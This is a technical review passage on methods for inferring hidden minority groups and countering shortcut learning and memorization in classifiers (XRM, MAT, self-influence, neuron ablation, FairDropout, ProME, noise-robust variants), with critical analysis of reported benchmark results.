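To test the discovered groups, Pezeshki and colleagues trained final models with group DRO. They used XRM's groups, human group labels, or only the class labels, and always measured worst-group accuracy on the human-labelled groups of the test set. Two versions of their paper give different results:

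| Dataset | Class labels only | Human groups | XRM groups | Human groups, other version | XRM groups, other version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 67.3% | 86.5% | 88.1% | 88.0% | 86.1% |
| CelebA | 68.4% | 88.3% | 89.1% | 88.7% | 88.5% |
| MultiNLI | 68.6% | 73.4% | 72.1% | 75.3% | 72.8% |
| CivilComments | 66.6% | 73.8% | 72.2% | 73.7% | 70.1% |

In the first version, XRM's groups beat the human labels on both image datasets and closed nearly all of the gap between class labels and human groups. In the other version, the human labels did better on all four datasets, and XRM closed about 85% of the gap. So it's safer to conclude that XRM comes close to human labels than that it beats them. Even so, XRM did much better than JTT when neither had group labels for training or tuning.

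How well XRM's groups work also depends on the method used to train the final model. When Pezeshki and colleagues replaced group DRO with subsampling, which discards examples until all groups are the same size, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 77.7% with XRM's groups and 87.1% with human ones. Reweighting by group size gave 82.0% and 87.3%. XRM's groups evidently differ from the human ones in ways that hurt group DRO less than they hurt the two simpler methods. On CivilComments, subsampling reached only 44.6% with XRM's groups, well below the 65.4% it reached with class labels alone.

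Across all seven datasets in the first version, group DRO scored 8 points higher on average with XRM's groups than with human ones (78.1% to 70.1%). That difference comes from one dataset of colored digits, where it scored 69.7% with XRM's groups and 10.1% with human ones. The human groups there record only which of two sources an image came from. Color agrees with the class label in 80% of one source and 90% of the other, so neither source isolates the images where the two disagree. Without this dataset, the average is about half a point higher with the human groups.

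Without group labels, BAM does about as well as XRM overall. BAM, which gives each example a variable to absorb memorization, averages 79.8% over the four datasets in the table above, while the two versions of XRM average 80.4% and 79.4%. BAM does better on CivilComments, and XRM does much better on CelebA. In the paper's text, JTT is the runner-up in this setting with an average of 58.9%, although the paper's own comparison includes BAM's higher result.

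*Learning to Split*, which Bao and Barzilay proposed in 2022, also uses held-out mistakes. It searches for the split of the data that makes a model trained on one part do worst on the other. It reached 86.1% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA, but a Waterbirds run took about 20 hours, compared with 10 minutes for XRM on the same hardware.

### Which part of XRM does the work?

Pezeshki and colleagues report that they removed splitting and flipping in turn and found both essential, but they give no figures. We therefore can't tell how much worse the groups become without flipping. That comparison would be the most direct test of their estimate that ordinary twins miss half of the minority.

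A third ingredient is the use of frozen features. For Waterbirds, CelebA and the other photographic benchmarks in the comparison with human labels, the twins are linear classifiers on top of a frozen, pretrained ResNet-50. As in uLA, the frozen features limit what the twins can learn, but they probably don't prevent memorization. A linear classifier can usually fit arbitrary labels when it has fewer than two training examples per feature, and each twin trains on about 2,400 images with 2,048 features each.

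XRM also worked in tests without a pretrained network. Pezeshki and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on Dominoes, a dataset of images with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a piece of clothing or a vehicle in the bottom half. The label depends on the bottom half, and the digit matches the label in 99% of the training images. With clothing, worst-group accuracy was 50.7% for standard training, 86.7% for group DRO with XRM's groups and 85.3% for group DRO with the true groups. With vehicles, the corresponding accuracies were 48.3%, 68.8% and 69.4%.

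They also used Dominoes to test which features the networks rely on. They blanked out the digit in each training image and compared the network's output before and after. With the digit gone, a standard network's output still varied somewhat with the clothing, so it had learned both features. The XRM network's output hardly varied at all, so it depended almost entirely on the digit. This is good evidence that label flipping works as intended, at least when the shortcut is this strong.

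XRM was also tested on PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven kinds of objects. The final model trains on three of the styles and has to classify images in the fourth. Its worst accuracy over the four test styles was 72.6% with standard training, 77.7% with the human style labels and 77.3% with XRM's two groups. In a control with randomly assigned groups it was 71.6%, so the gain comes from how XRM divides the images. XRM's groups matched the styles only partly. They separated nearly all the paintings of houses from all the sketches of houses, but every image of a dog was in the same group.

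### Putting held-out predictions into the loss

XRM turns held-out predictions into a yes-or-no label for each example. Memorization-aware training (MAT), which Bayat and colleagues propose, uses the probabilities directly. It takes a trained pair of XRM twins and adds the logarithm of their held-out probabilities to the final model's scores during training:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \ell\left(\text{softmax}\left(f(x_i) + \log \bar p^{\,\text{ho}}(\cdot \mid x_i)\right),\; y_i\right)$$

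Here $f(x_i)$ contains the final model's class scores, softmax turns scores into probabilities, and $\bar p^{\,\text{ho}}$ is a calibrated version of the held-out probabilities. The added term plays the same role as in uLA, except that it comes from the held-out twin, which can't have memorized the example. uLA's linear classifier trained on the same images and might have memorized some of them.

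Suppose there are two classes and the twins give an exception's true label a calibrated probability of 0.05. The added terms are $\log 0.05 \approx -3.00$ for the true label and $\log 0.95 \approx -0.05$ for the other, so the final model has to score the true label about 2.9 higher than the other label to give it a probability of one half. For a majority example whose true label gets 0.95, the added terms favor the true label by about 2.9.

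With the group sizes of Waterbirds, these probabilities make the two groups' pulls on the shortcut's weight cancel almost exactly. At the start of training, the final model scores both labels equally. Each example then pulls on the weights in proportion to the probability of its wrong label, which is 0.05 for a majority example and 0.95 for an exception. The majority pulls the shortcut's weight one way with a force of $4{,}555 \times 0.05 \approx 228$, and the exceptions pull it the other way with a force of $240 \times 0.95 = 228$. Both groups pull a core feature's weight in the same direction, so the model learns the core feature first. In standard training, every example would start with a probability of 0.5, and the majority would pull the shortcut's weight much harder than the exceptions.

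This balance depends on the calibration. The XRM twins are often very sure of wrong answers, and MAT makes them surer still by dividing their scores by a temperature between 0.001 and 0.1. The raw probability of an exception's true label could then be practically zero, and its logarithm would swamp everything else. MAT therefore replaces the raw probabilities by

$$\bar p^{\,\text{ho}}(y \mid x) = \sum_{y'} p(y \mid y')\, p(y' \mid x)$$

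where $p(y' \mid x)$ is the twins' probability for label $y'$, and $p(y \mid y')$ is how often the true label is $y$ when the twins answer $y'$, estimated from the training set.

In Waterbirds, a land background appears with a landbird in 3,498 cases and with a waterbird in 56. If the twins answered purely by the background, a waterbird on land would have to overcome a gap of $\log(3{,}498/56) \approx 4.1$, and a landbird on water a gap of $\log(1{,}057/184) \approx 1.7$. The calibration gives the smallest group the largest adjustment, so it also corrects for the imbalance between the labels.

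### Where MAT gains and loses

Bayat and colleagues compared MAT with group DRO on XRM's groups, using the higher set of XRM results. The worst-group accuracies were:

| Dataset | XRM and group DRO, no group labels | MAT, no group labels | MAT, labelled validation set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.1% | 88.1% | 88.1% |
| CelebA | 89.1% | 89.9% | 90.5% |
| MultiNLI | 72.1% | 73.0% | 74.6% |
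| CivilComments | 72.2% | 68.1% | 74.0% |

Without group labels, MAT's worst-group accuracy is tied on Waterbirds and less than a point higher on CelebA and MultiNLI, where results vary by about a point from run to run. On CivilComments, it is 4 points lower, well outside the variation between runs. MAT's average accuracy is higher on all four datasets, most clearly on MultiNLI (79.6% compared with 75.8%).

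The last column suggests why. With a labelled validation set, MAT reaches 74.0% on CivilComments. Its training loss is the same in both cases, and only the groups used to choose settings and the stopping point differ. The 6-point drop must therefore come from choosing the wrong model, not from the held-out probabilities in the loss. XRM's inferred validation groups seem to work poorly for choosing models on this dataset, although they hurt group DRO less.

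The stopping point matters for MAT because its shift loses influence as training continues. Bayat and colleagues say that shifting the scores is more robust than reweighting and reduces the need for precise early stopping. They support this with a logistic regression on 100 points. Reweighting some of the points changed the path of training but not its endpoint, the max-margin classifier, while a shift led to a different classifier. However, the shift in that demonstration grows in proportion to the size of the weights, whereas the shift in MAT's loss stays fixed.

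For a linear model that can fit every example, a fixed shift doesn't change where training ends. Once the model's own margin $m$ on an exception is large, the loss with a shift of 2.94 is

$$\log\left(1 + e^{-(m - 2.94)}\right) \approx 19\, e^{-m}$$

which is the same as giving the exception a weight of 19. As Sagawa and colleagues found, reweighting does little for a model that has the capacity to memorize. MAT would therefore be expected to help mainly while weight decay or a limited training time keeps the weights small. In their simulations, MAT did learn the core feature where standard training memorized the exceptions, and it also did so with two shortcuts at once. Those runs were of finite length, so they are consistent with this.

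### Setting part of the data aside

A simpler option is to train on one part of the data and use a reserved part to find or correct the network's mistakes. Automatic feature reweighting (AFR), by Qiu and colleagues (2023), trains a standard network on most of the data, then retrains only its last layer on the rest, with more weight on examples the network predicted poorly. Classifier retraining on independent splits (CRIS, 2022) also retrains the final classifier on data the rest of the network did not train on.

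AFR raises an exception's weight when the network gives the right label a low probability, even if the network still classifies the example correctly. In Bayat and colleagues' comparison, where both methods used group-labelled validation data, AFR had a higher worst-group accuracy than MAT on Waterbirds (90.4% to 88.1%), but MAT did better on CelebA (90.5% to 82.0%), CivilComments (74.0% to 68.7%) and, by about a point, MultiNLI. So on some datasets it can be enough to train the first model normally and reserve part of the data, without trying to make that model worse.

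Holding out data affects the smallest group most. If a method reserved a fifth of Waterbirds, that part would contain about 11 of the 56 waterbirds on land, and the network could memorize the other 45. XRM gets a held-out prediction for all 56, but each twin trains on only about 28 of them. This need not hurt identification, because a twin can learn the shortcut nearly as well from half of the thousands of examples that share it, while the core feature is harder to learn with less data. A small majority group is a bigger danger, because the twins would then also misclassify many of the majority examples they hadn't seen.

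### When the core feature is the easier one

XRM assumes that whatever the twins learn most readily is the shortcut. Pezeshki and colleagues tested what happens when that assumption is false, using four versions of a task with colored digits. In two, the digit's shape is the core feature and color is the shortcut, and in the other two the roles are reversed. Color is easier to learn in all four. The shortcut agrees with the label in only 10% of the test images.

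| Core feature | Agreement with the label in training | Standard training | XRM and group DRO | Core feature alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | Shape 75%, color 85% | 37% | 71% | 75% |
| Shape | Shape 85%, color 75% | 67% | 82% | 85% |
| Color | Shape 85%, color 75% | 75% | 40% | 75% |
| Color | Shape 75%, color 85% | 85% | 57% | 85% |

XRM comes close to the best possible accuracy when shape is the core feature but does badly when color is. The twins then learn color, so their mistakes mark the images whose color disagrees with the label, and the final model learns to rely less on color. EIIL failed in much the same way when the digit's shape became the better predictor.

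The first and last rows have the same statistics in training, and so do the two middle rows. Nothing in the pooled training data shows whether shape or color is the one to trust, so no method that uses only those data can be right in both cases of a pair. (The accuracies in the first and last rows don't quite fit this account. A single classifier that scored 71% on the first test would score well below 57% on the last, so the runs must have differed in some way besides the test.)

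Standard training matched the core feature's accuracy in both cases where XRM failed. Comparing the two methods on a small test set would show which one to use, provided that color and shape disagree more often in it than in training and its labels follow the core feature. Without such data, someone who knows the task well enough has to decide which feature the model should ignore.

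## What traces does memorization leave once training error is zero?

Held-out predictions require at least one extra network that did not train on the example. It would be simpler to examine the fully trained network for signs of which examples it memorized. In the small example, one such sign is the weight on an example's own noise, which is about 16 times larger for an exception than for a majority example. A real network has no separate weight for each example, so researchers have to look for less direct signs.

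A trace of memorization can differ clearly between known groups and still be of little use for finding an unlabelled group. Suppose some score is high for 90% of the blond men in CelebA and for 10% of everyone else. In a sample of 100 blond men and 100 other people, 90% of the high scorers would be blond men. In the full training set, where blond men are 1,387 of 162,770 examples, they would be about 7% of the high scorers. Most studies of memorized minorities compare groups the researchers already know, and few report recall or precision.

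### Removing one example from training

The most direct measure of memorization is self-influence, the change in an example's predicted probability when we remove that example from training:

$$\text{self-influence}(i) = \hat p_{D}(y_i \mid x_i) - \hat p_{D \setminus i}(y_i \mid x_i)$$

Here $\hat p_D$ is the probability from a model trained on the whole dataset $D$, and $\hat p_{D \setminus i}$ is the probability from a model trained without example $i$. The small example uses margins instead of probabilities. Removing an exception lowers its margin from 1 to -0.88, while removing a majority example lowers its margin only to 0.88.

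Once a network has confidently fitted every training example, the first term is close to 1 for all of them. Ranking examples by self-influence is then nearly the same as ranking them by held-out predictions, except that each model holds out one example instead of half the data. Self-influence therefore doesn't need training errors, but it shares a weakness with other held-out tests, because it is low for exceptions that the network would have classified correctly without training on them.

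Bayat and colleagues estimated self-influence for the Waterbirds training images. With standard training, minority groups had higher scores than majority groups. For example, waterbirds on land scored higher than waterbirds on water. With MAT, which uses held-out predictions in its loss, scores were lower overall and had similar distributions in the minority and majority groups. Group DRO also lowered the scores somewhat, mainly for waterbirds on land.

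The lower scores under MAT are not independent evidence that less memorization caused the better accuracy. A network that has learned to recognize the birds gives a held-out exception a higher probability, which by definition lowers the exception's self-influence. Bayat and colleagues also compared only known groups, by plotting their score distributions, and did not test how many exceptions a threshold on the score would find.

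Computing self-influence exactly for Waterbirds would take 4,795 extra training runs, so they used an approximation called TRAK, which Park and colleagues introduced in 2023. TRAK computes the gradient of the network's output for each example, compresses it with a random projection, and treats the network as a linear model of the compressed gradients. For such a model, a formula gives the approximate effect of removing one example. The estimated effect of an example on its own output is

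$$(1-p_i)\; g_i^\top (G^\top G)^{-1} g_i$$

where $g_i$ is the example's compressed gradient, the matrix $G$ contains the gradients of all examples, and $p_i$ is the probability of the right label. TRAK averages each of the two factors over several saved models.

The first factor is the example's remaining training error, and the second is large when the example's gradient is unusual. TRAK's estimates therefore depend on training error, while self-influence itself does not. If the network assigns every training label a probability near 1, the estimates are all close to zero, even for examples whose true self-influence is close to 1. Bayat and colleagues used checkpoints saved during training, and some of these may date from before the network had memorized the exceptions.

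### Errors too small to count

A network with no training errors can still have a slightly higher loss on some examples than on others. In the small example with the logistic loss, each step of gradient descent raises the weight on an example's own noise in proportion to its remaining error, $1-p_i$. In the long run, the noise weights of exceptions and majority examples grow in a fixed ratio of 16 to 1, so the remaining error stays about 16 times larger for an exception than for a majority example, even as both shrink towards zero. A ranking by loss therefore still puts all 240 exceptions first, although the error set is empty.

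A method that Ahn and colleagues proposed in 2022 can make use of such differences. It trains a first model, computes the gradient of each example's loss, and then trains the final model on examples drawn with probability proportional to the size of their gradients. For a logistic regression on features $\phi(x)$, the size is

$$(1-p_i)\,\|\phi(x_i)\|$$

These gradients also vanish as the model fits the data, but the sampling depends only on their relative sizes. In the small example, exceptions are 5% of the training set but would make up about 46% of the draws, even though the first model makes no training errors.

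This probably doesn't work as well in a real network. The proportions settle only after long training, and by then the losses may be too small for the computer to represent accurately. Some images are also harder to classify than others, which affects their losses whether or not they contradict the shortcut. Ahn and colleagues judged their method mainly by the final model's accuracy on synthetic and real datasets. Higher accuracy suggests that the sampling favored useful examples, but it doesn't measure how many of those examples were exceptions.

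### Records of earlier mistakes

Engineers who record each example's prediction throughout training can also use mistakes that later disappear to find minority groups. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues (2021) called an example forgettable if the model learned it and later got it wrong again, or never learned it at all. They found that forgettable examples are related to the minorities in three language datasets, including MultiNLI. Training their models again on only the forgettable examples improved accuracy on test data that differ from the training data.

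An exception doesn't have to be forgettable in this sense. In the small example, the margin of an exception crosses zero once and then stays positive, so a fully trained model has learned every exception without forgetting any. In real training, each step uses only a few examples, so an exception near the boundary may change sides several times. Without such changes, the useful part of the record would be when the model first gets each example right. In the small example, that time separates the groups perfectly, without anyone having to choose a stopping point in advance. But it is still a record of training errors, and it is lost if nobody saved it.

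### Switching off neurons

Another way to look for memorization is to disable parts of a trained network and see which predictions change. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (You, Dai and colleagues, 2025) reports this test on a ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds. The researchers set the weights of a few neurons (here, channels of the convolutional layers) to zero and measured how much each group's training accuracy changed. They chose the neurons by either the size of their weights or the size of the gradient of one group's loss.

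When they removed the three neurons with the largest gradients, accuracy on the majority groups changed by at most 2.15 points. Removing only two neurons changed accuracy on a minority group by up to 11.96 points. Selecting by weight size, which needs no group labels, gave these changes in training accuracy, in percentage points:

| Neurons removed | Landbirds on land | Landbirds on water | Waterbirds on land | Waterbirds on water |
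|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 4.9 | 3.6 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 10.7 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 3.7 | 20.7 | 4.6 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 4.1 | 20.0 | 9.1 | 1.4 |

Replacing the weights with small random values had similar effects, but adding a little noise to them had much smaller effects. The sensitive neurons were spread over several layers, including early ones. On CelebA, removing the largest neuron changed training accuracy by 10.2 points for blond men and by 0.3 to 4.9 points for the other groups.

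You and colleagues conclude that a few neurons memorize the minority examples. A simpler explanation is that minority images lie closer to the decision boundary, so almost any damage to the network changes their predictions. In support of their conclusion, they report that removing up to three neurons changed minority-group accuracy less on test images than on training images in five of six comparisons. This supports memorization, but not strongly, because the network classified only 36% and 57% of the minority test images correctly. Removing neurons could therefore correct some answers and spoil others without changing the accuracy much. Removing neurons chosen at random would be a useful comparison.

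This network had also not reached zero training error. You and colleagues kept the version with the best worst-group validation accuracy, which correctly classified only 47.8% of the training images of landbirds on water and 69.6% of those of waterbirds on land. Based on the group sizes, it made 231 training errors, 113 of them on minority images. Collecting those errors would have found 47% of the two minority groups with a precision of 49%, so the experiment doesn't show what remains when there are no errors to collect.

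Switching off neurons looks like a worse way to find those images. If the changes after switching off five neurons all went in one direction within each group, they affected about 41 minority images and 143 majority images. Recall would be about 17% and precision about 22%. On CelebA, the 10.2% change among blond men amounts to about 142 images, while changes of a few percent in the larger groups add up to well over a thousand.

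You et al. then tested whether interfering with these neurons makes a network more robust. After 40 epochs of standard training, they repeatedly made a copy of the network without the 0.01% of neurons that had the largest weights or gradients. They trained the original to represent each image much as the copy did, while still predicting the label. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 64.0% to 80.9% when they selected neurons by weight size, and from 47.0% to 55.6% on CelebA.

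The results depended heavily on the settings. On Waterbirds, starting the procedure after 30 epochs gave only 65.9%, and replacing the squared loss with cross-entropy gave 71.3%. The procedure also trains the network to represent two altered versions of an image alike, which might help by itself. A run that included this step but removed no neurons would show how much the removal contributes. The version that selects by gradients used the training examples with the highest loss, so it also depends on training errors.

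### How many neurons does it take to flip a prediction?

In *FairDropout*, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2025) took 100 images of blond men and 100 from the other groups of CelebA, all from the training set of a ResNet-50. For each image, they removed neurons one at a time until the prediction flipped. At each step, they chose the neuron whose removal they expected to do the most harm to the prediction for that image and the least to predictions for a random batch of other images. Maini and colleagues developed this search in 2023 to locate memorized examples with wrong labels.

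Images of blond men took considerably fewer removals to flip. Closeness to the decision boundary could explain this too, but it has more trouble explaining a second result. When Nanfack and Belilovsky removed the neurons they had found for each blond man separately, worst-group accuracy on the test set improved in about 75% of cases. Flipping a correct prediction for a blond man pushes the network towards "not blond" on that image. If the removal had pushed all images the same way, the network would have recognized fewer unseen blond men, not more. The removed neurons therefore seem to have helped with one training image while hurting on new ones.

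The number of removals doesn't depend on group labels, so one could compute it for every training image and flag the lowest counts. Nanfack and Belilovsky did not test this, and half their sample was blond men, so any threshold looks far more precise there than it would in the full training set. The search would also have to run separately for each of the 162,770 images.

### Reserving neurons for memorization

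Nanfack and Belilovsky then used example-tied dropout to reserve some neurons for memorization from the beginning. This technique adds a layer that divides the neurons before it into two sets. The first set, a share $p_{\text{gen}}$ of the neurons, is active for every example. During training, each example also activates its own fixed random share $p_{\text{mem}}$ of the second set. At test time, the whole second set is off. With 1,000 neurons and both shares set to 0.2, each example trains with 200 common neurons and about 160 of the other 800, and the finished model uses only the 200.

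On CelebA, with both shares at 0.2, worst-group accuracy was around 45% with the memorizing neurons on, about the same as after standard training, and around 80% with them off. They also compared the method, FairDropout, with others on five datasets. MetaShift contains photographs of cats and dogs, with indoor and outdoor backgrounds as the shortcut. MIMIC-CXR contains chest X-rays, and its groups combine the diagnosis with race and gender. None of the methods had group labels for training or tuning, and the worst-group accuracies were:

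| Dataset | Standard training | JTT | FairDropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 57.6% | 71.2% | 77.8% |
| CelebA | 69.1% | 48.3% | 75.6% |
| MetaShift | 82.1% | 82.6% | 85.9% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 65.1% | 70.3% |
| MIMIC-CXR | 68.6% | 64.9% | 70.6% |

FairDropout beat standard training and JTT on all five, though by small margins on some. On Waterbirds, it did worse than deep feature reweighting, which retrains only a network's last layer on validation data and reached 89.0%. FairDropout's results also depend on its settings. On CelebA with $p_{\text{mem}}$ at 0.1, worst-group accuracy fell from 71.7% to 56.1% when $p_{\text{gen}}$ rose from 0.2 to 0.5.

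BAM also stores memorization separately, in its variables, but removing them exposes the exceptions as mistakes, whereas removing FairDropout's memorizing neurons lets the network get more of the unseen exceptions right. This is possibly because many examples share each memorizing neuron. With $p_{\text{mem}}$ at 0.2, each one trains on about 32,500 CelebA images, enough to learn the shortcut as well, so turning these neurons off may remove part of the shortcut along with the memorized details. This helps the finished model but makes its mistakes less useful for finding the minority. Nanfack and Belilovsky don't use the method to identify minority examples, so its accuracy doesn't measure recall or precision.

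### Prototype margins

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ProME*, split the training set by a score that at first seems unrelated to training errors. They average the network's representations of all images in a class to get the class's prototype, and compare each image with the two prototypes:

$$s(x, y) = \cos(\phi(x), \mu_y) - \cos(\phi(x), \mu_{1-y})$$

Here $\phi(x)$ is the representation of the image, $\mu_y$ is the prototype of its labelled class and $\mu_{1-y}$ is that of the other class. The half of the training set with the lowest margins forms one group, and the rest forms the other. The network then continues training with a penalty on differences between the two groups.

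The prototypes also serve as the classifier during this training. Wang and colleagues prove that the margin is proportional to the classifier's output, with its sign set by the label. The margin is therefore negative exactly when the classifier gets the image wrong, and a lower margin always means a higher loss. Like the loss, the margin measures how well the network fits each training example.

They have two advantages over an error set. A split at the median never leaves one half empty, even when there are no errors. A prototype is also an average, taken over more than a thousand images in Waterbirds, so a single exception hardly moves it and the classifier itself can memorize little. But the network that produces the representations can still memorize. The proof that all exceptions land in the lower half assumes that each example's own noise is too weak to hide the effect of the shortcut,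 and memorization can break this assumption. ProME makes the split after only five epochs of standard training, so it also relies on early stopping.

Wang and colleagues report that exceptions make up 68% of the low-margin group and 1% of the high-margin group. These shares must come from test images, half of which contradict the shortcut. In the training set, the 240 exceptions could make up at most 10% of either half. For the training images, they give a balanced accuracy of 74%, which is the average of two shares: exceptions in the lower half and majority images in the upper half. Together with the group sizes, this implies the recall and precision in the last row:

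| Waterbirds images selected | Recall, both minority groups | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| JTT's error set | 49% | 46% |
| Training errors of the network that You and colleagues damaged | 47% | 49% |
| ProME's low-margin half | about 96% | about 10% |

The low-margin half contains nearly every exception, but also about 2,170 majority images, so exceptions are only twice as common there as in the whole training set. That difference may be enough for a method that compares the two halves, but not for one that needs a short list of likely exceptions.

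Splitting the training images by ordinary loss worked about as well as splitting them by margin. Before Wang and colleagues refitted the last layer with group-labelled validation data, worst-group accuracy was 78.9% with the margin split and 81.2% with the loss split. After refitting, it was 90.3% and 91.6%. With three runs each, these differences are within the usual variation, which is expected because both scores rank the training images in the same order.

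## How can a memorized minority be told apart from mislabelled examples?

A photograph of a waterbird on land contradicts the shortcut, and so does a photograph of a landbird on land mislabelled "waterbird". A network fits both late in training, using details specific to each image, and its predictions disagree with both labels if it did not train on those images. Giving the first photograph extra weight helps the final model recognize waterbirds, but giving the mislabelled one extra weight trains it to classify landbirds as waterbirds.

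In the small example without a core feature, a genuine exception and a mislabelled example are identical. Each has a label, a shortcut that points the other way and its own noise vector, so no measurement can separate them. Only a core feature would distinguish them, because it supports the label of a genuine exception and contradicts the label of a mislabelled example.

Methods for noisy labels therefore conflict with methods for hidden groups. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2022) point out in *Improving group robustness under noisy labels using predictive uncertainty* that the first trust examples with low loss, while the second favor those with high loss.

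### What wrong labels do to an error set

JTT worked despite low precision because the extra images in its error set were correctly labelled. Kumar makes the same argument about a detector that flagged roughly twice as many Waterbirds images as there are minority images. Worst-group accuracy still rose from 57.3% to 80.8% in a single run. The argument doesn't hold when the extra images are mislabelled.

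Suppose random errors flip 10% of the Waterbirds labels. About 350 of the 3,498 landbirds on land are then labelled "waterbird", and about 50 of the 56 waterbirds on land keep their correct label. An identification model that predicts the label from the background misclassifies all 400, about 350 of which are label errors. If each misclassified example is copied 100 times, the final model trains on about 35,000 wrongly labelled landbirds on land and about 3,150 correctly labelled ones. The wrongly labelled copies outnumber the correctly labelled landbirds on land when $\lambda_{\text{up}}\,p > 1-p$, where $\lambda_{\text{up}}$ is the number of copies and $p$ is the share of wrong labels. For $\lambda_{\text{up}} = 100$, this happens when $p$ is above about 1%.

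Oh and colleagues flipped training labels at random and measured worst-group accuracy:

| Dataset | Method | No added noise | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Standard training | 68.7% | 64.8% | 64.9% | 62.9% |
| Waterbirds | JTT | 84.6% | 56.5% | 6.0% | 2.7% |
| Waterbirds | Learning from Failure | 71.0% | 71.0% | 72.6% | 66.0% |
| CelebA | Standard training | 48.7% | 47.7% | 48.0% | 48.5% |
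| CelebA | JTT | 82.2% | 74.8% | 24.5% | 15.1% |
| CelebA | Learning from Failure | 78.8% | 8.0% | 2.7% | 5.2% |

Label noise lowers the accuracy of standard training only slightly, so most of the damage comes from the reweighting. With 20% noise, JTT's average accuracy on Waterbirds was 13.5%, far below the 50% expected from random guessing. The final model had learned to give the wrong answer, as expected if copies with wrong labels outnumbered those with correct ones. With 10% noise, the average was 67.0%, higher than expected from the count above, perhaps because the identification model did not misclassify every mislabelled image.

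In *Look Beyond Bias with Entropic Adversarial Data Augmentation* (2023), Learning from Failure collapsed within a few iterations on colored digits with only 1% random labels, and never recovered. All digits of a class had the same color, so the only images that contradicted the color shortcut were mislabelled ones.

### Removing outliers from the error set

Chen, Kruengkrai and Yamagishi (2022), in *Outlier-Aware Training for Improving Group Accuracy Disparities*, add one step to JTT. Before they give the error set extra weight, they remove the examples that look least like the rest of their class. The measure is the Mahalanobis distance, which takes into account how widely a class spreads in each direction:

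$$M(z) = \sqrt{(z-\mu_y)^\top \Sigma_y^{-1} (z-\mu_y)}$$

Here $z$ is the network's representation of the example, and $\mu_y$ and $\Sigma_y$ are the mean and covariance of the representations of examples with the same label. They compare the distance with a chi-squared distribution at a critical value of 0.001. The distribution's degrees of freedom would normally equal the number of dimensions, but they tried 4, 5 and 6 and kept the value that gave the best worst-group accuracy on labelled validation data. Because the cut-off was tuned this way, 0.001 is not its false-alarm rate.

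The tests used MultiNLI and FEVER, a collection of claims that a model has to classify as supported by the evidence, refuted by it, or neither. Negation words are the shortcut in both datasets.

| Dataset | Accuracy | Standard training | JTT | JTT without outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | Average | 87.8% | 86.8% | 87.4% |
| FEVER | Worst group | 48.6% | 50.5% | 50.2% |
| MultiNLI | Average | 84.9% | 83.0% | 83.0% |
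| MultiNLI | Worst group | 72.0% | 75.5% | 77.3% |

The gains were small, at 1.8 points on MultiNLI's worst group and 0.6 points on FEVER's average, and FEVER's worst group did not improve. Chen and colleagues also checked samples by hand and found 24 annotation errors among 100 FEVER outliers, compared with one among 100 other examples. One of the mislabelled outliers was a claim that a song came out in 1968, labelled as supported by evidence that gives the year as 1998. On MultiNLI the counts were 10 among the outliers and 4 among the other examples. The outliers contained more errors, but at least three quarters of those checked had none.

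A correctly labelled minority example can also be an outlier, because the class mean mostly reflects the majority. In FEVER, almost all the outliers came from the "supported" class, which also contains the worst group (supported claims with a negation word), so the filter may have removed some of the examples JTT needed. In MultiNLI, where the worst group did improve, the filter removed hardly any of that group's members.

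### Uncertainty instead of errors

The label determines whether a prediction counts as an error, but it doesn't affect the model's confidence in that prediction. Suppose the earlier small example, with a faint core feature of size 0.2, also includes a few mislabelled majority examples, too few to affect the weights. Held-out margins are then about -0.35 for a genuine exception and -0.92 for a mislabelled majority example. Both are errors, but the model's confidence is low on the exception, where the core feature and the shortcut disagree, and high on the mislabelled example, where they agree and only the label is wrong.

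Oh and colleagues use this difference in a method named END, which selects the training examples whose predictions have the highest entropy, $-\sum_y p_y \log p_y$, and repeats them in the final model's training data. In a linear model with many binary features, they prove that high-entropy examples mostly lack the features that make their class easy to recognize. They also prove that the share of wrong labels among these examples is no higher than in the data as a whole, whereas the share among high-loss examples is higher.

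Memorization would remove this signal, because a network that has memorized every image makes confident predictions on all of them. END's identification model therefore uses the loss $2(1-p)$, which is twice the generalized cross-entropy with $q = 1$, and a penalty on overconfidence. It also averages the predictions of several snapshots from a deliberately noisy training run.

Adding 30% noise lowered worst-group accuracy from 82.8% to 81.8% on Waterbirds and from 82.6% to 77.8% on CelebA. The selection was still rough, since minority images made up at most 30% of the selected set on Waterbirds at that noise level, compared with 5% of the training data.

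Using uncertainty to tell minority examples from mislabelled ones also requires a model that has learned something about the core feature. Otherwise the model is equally sure of both. XRM's twin models rely almost entirely on the shortcut, so their confidence should do little to distinguish the two.

### Letting the neighbors vote

Another approach is to correct the labels first and look for the minority afterward. It builds on regularized annotation of domains (RAD). *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise* (Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues, 2024) introduced RAD, which trains a linear classifier on frozen features with a strong penalty on the weights' absolute values, treats the examples it misclassifies as the minority, and retrains the last layer, counting those examples more heavily. The "domain label noise" in the title means errors in the group labels. These can't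 affect RAD, which doesn't use group labels, but errors in the class labels can.

The same researchers treated class-label noise in a follow-up, Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading*. Their kNN-RAD finds each example's $k$ nearest neighbors in the network's representation, replaces its label with the one most of them have, and then runs RAD. Jo and colleagues later tested kNN-RAD with noise in every stage of training. The worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds were:

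| Method | Data with wrong labels | No added noise | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAD | Last-layer data only | 91.2% | 79.3% | 50.7% | 19.5% |
| kNN-RAD | Last-layer data only | 90.9% | 90.7% | 89.9% | 86.9% |
| kNN-RAD, tested by Jo and colleagues | All training data | 91.0% | 82.4% | 74.7% | 68.9% |

The vote works very well in the second row, but under favorable conditions. The representation comes from a network trained on clean labels, which has already separated the two kinds of bird. The last-layer data are half of the Waterbirds validation set, where each bird type appears equally often on both backgrounds, so there is no rare combination for the vote to erase. CelebA is a better test because the shortcut is still strong in its last-layer data. With 30% noise, kNN-RAD reached 79.5% on CelebA, while plain RAD reached 0%.

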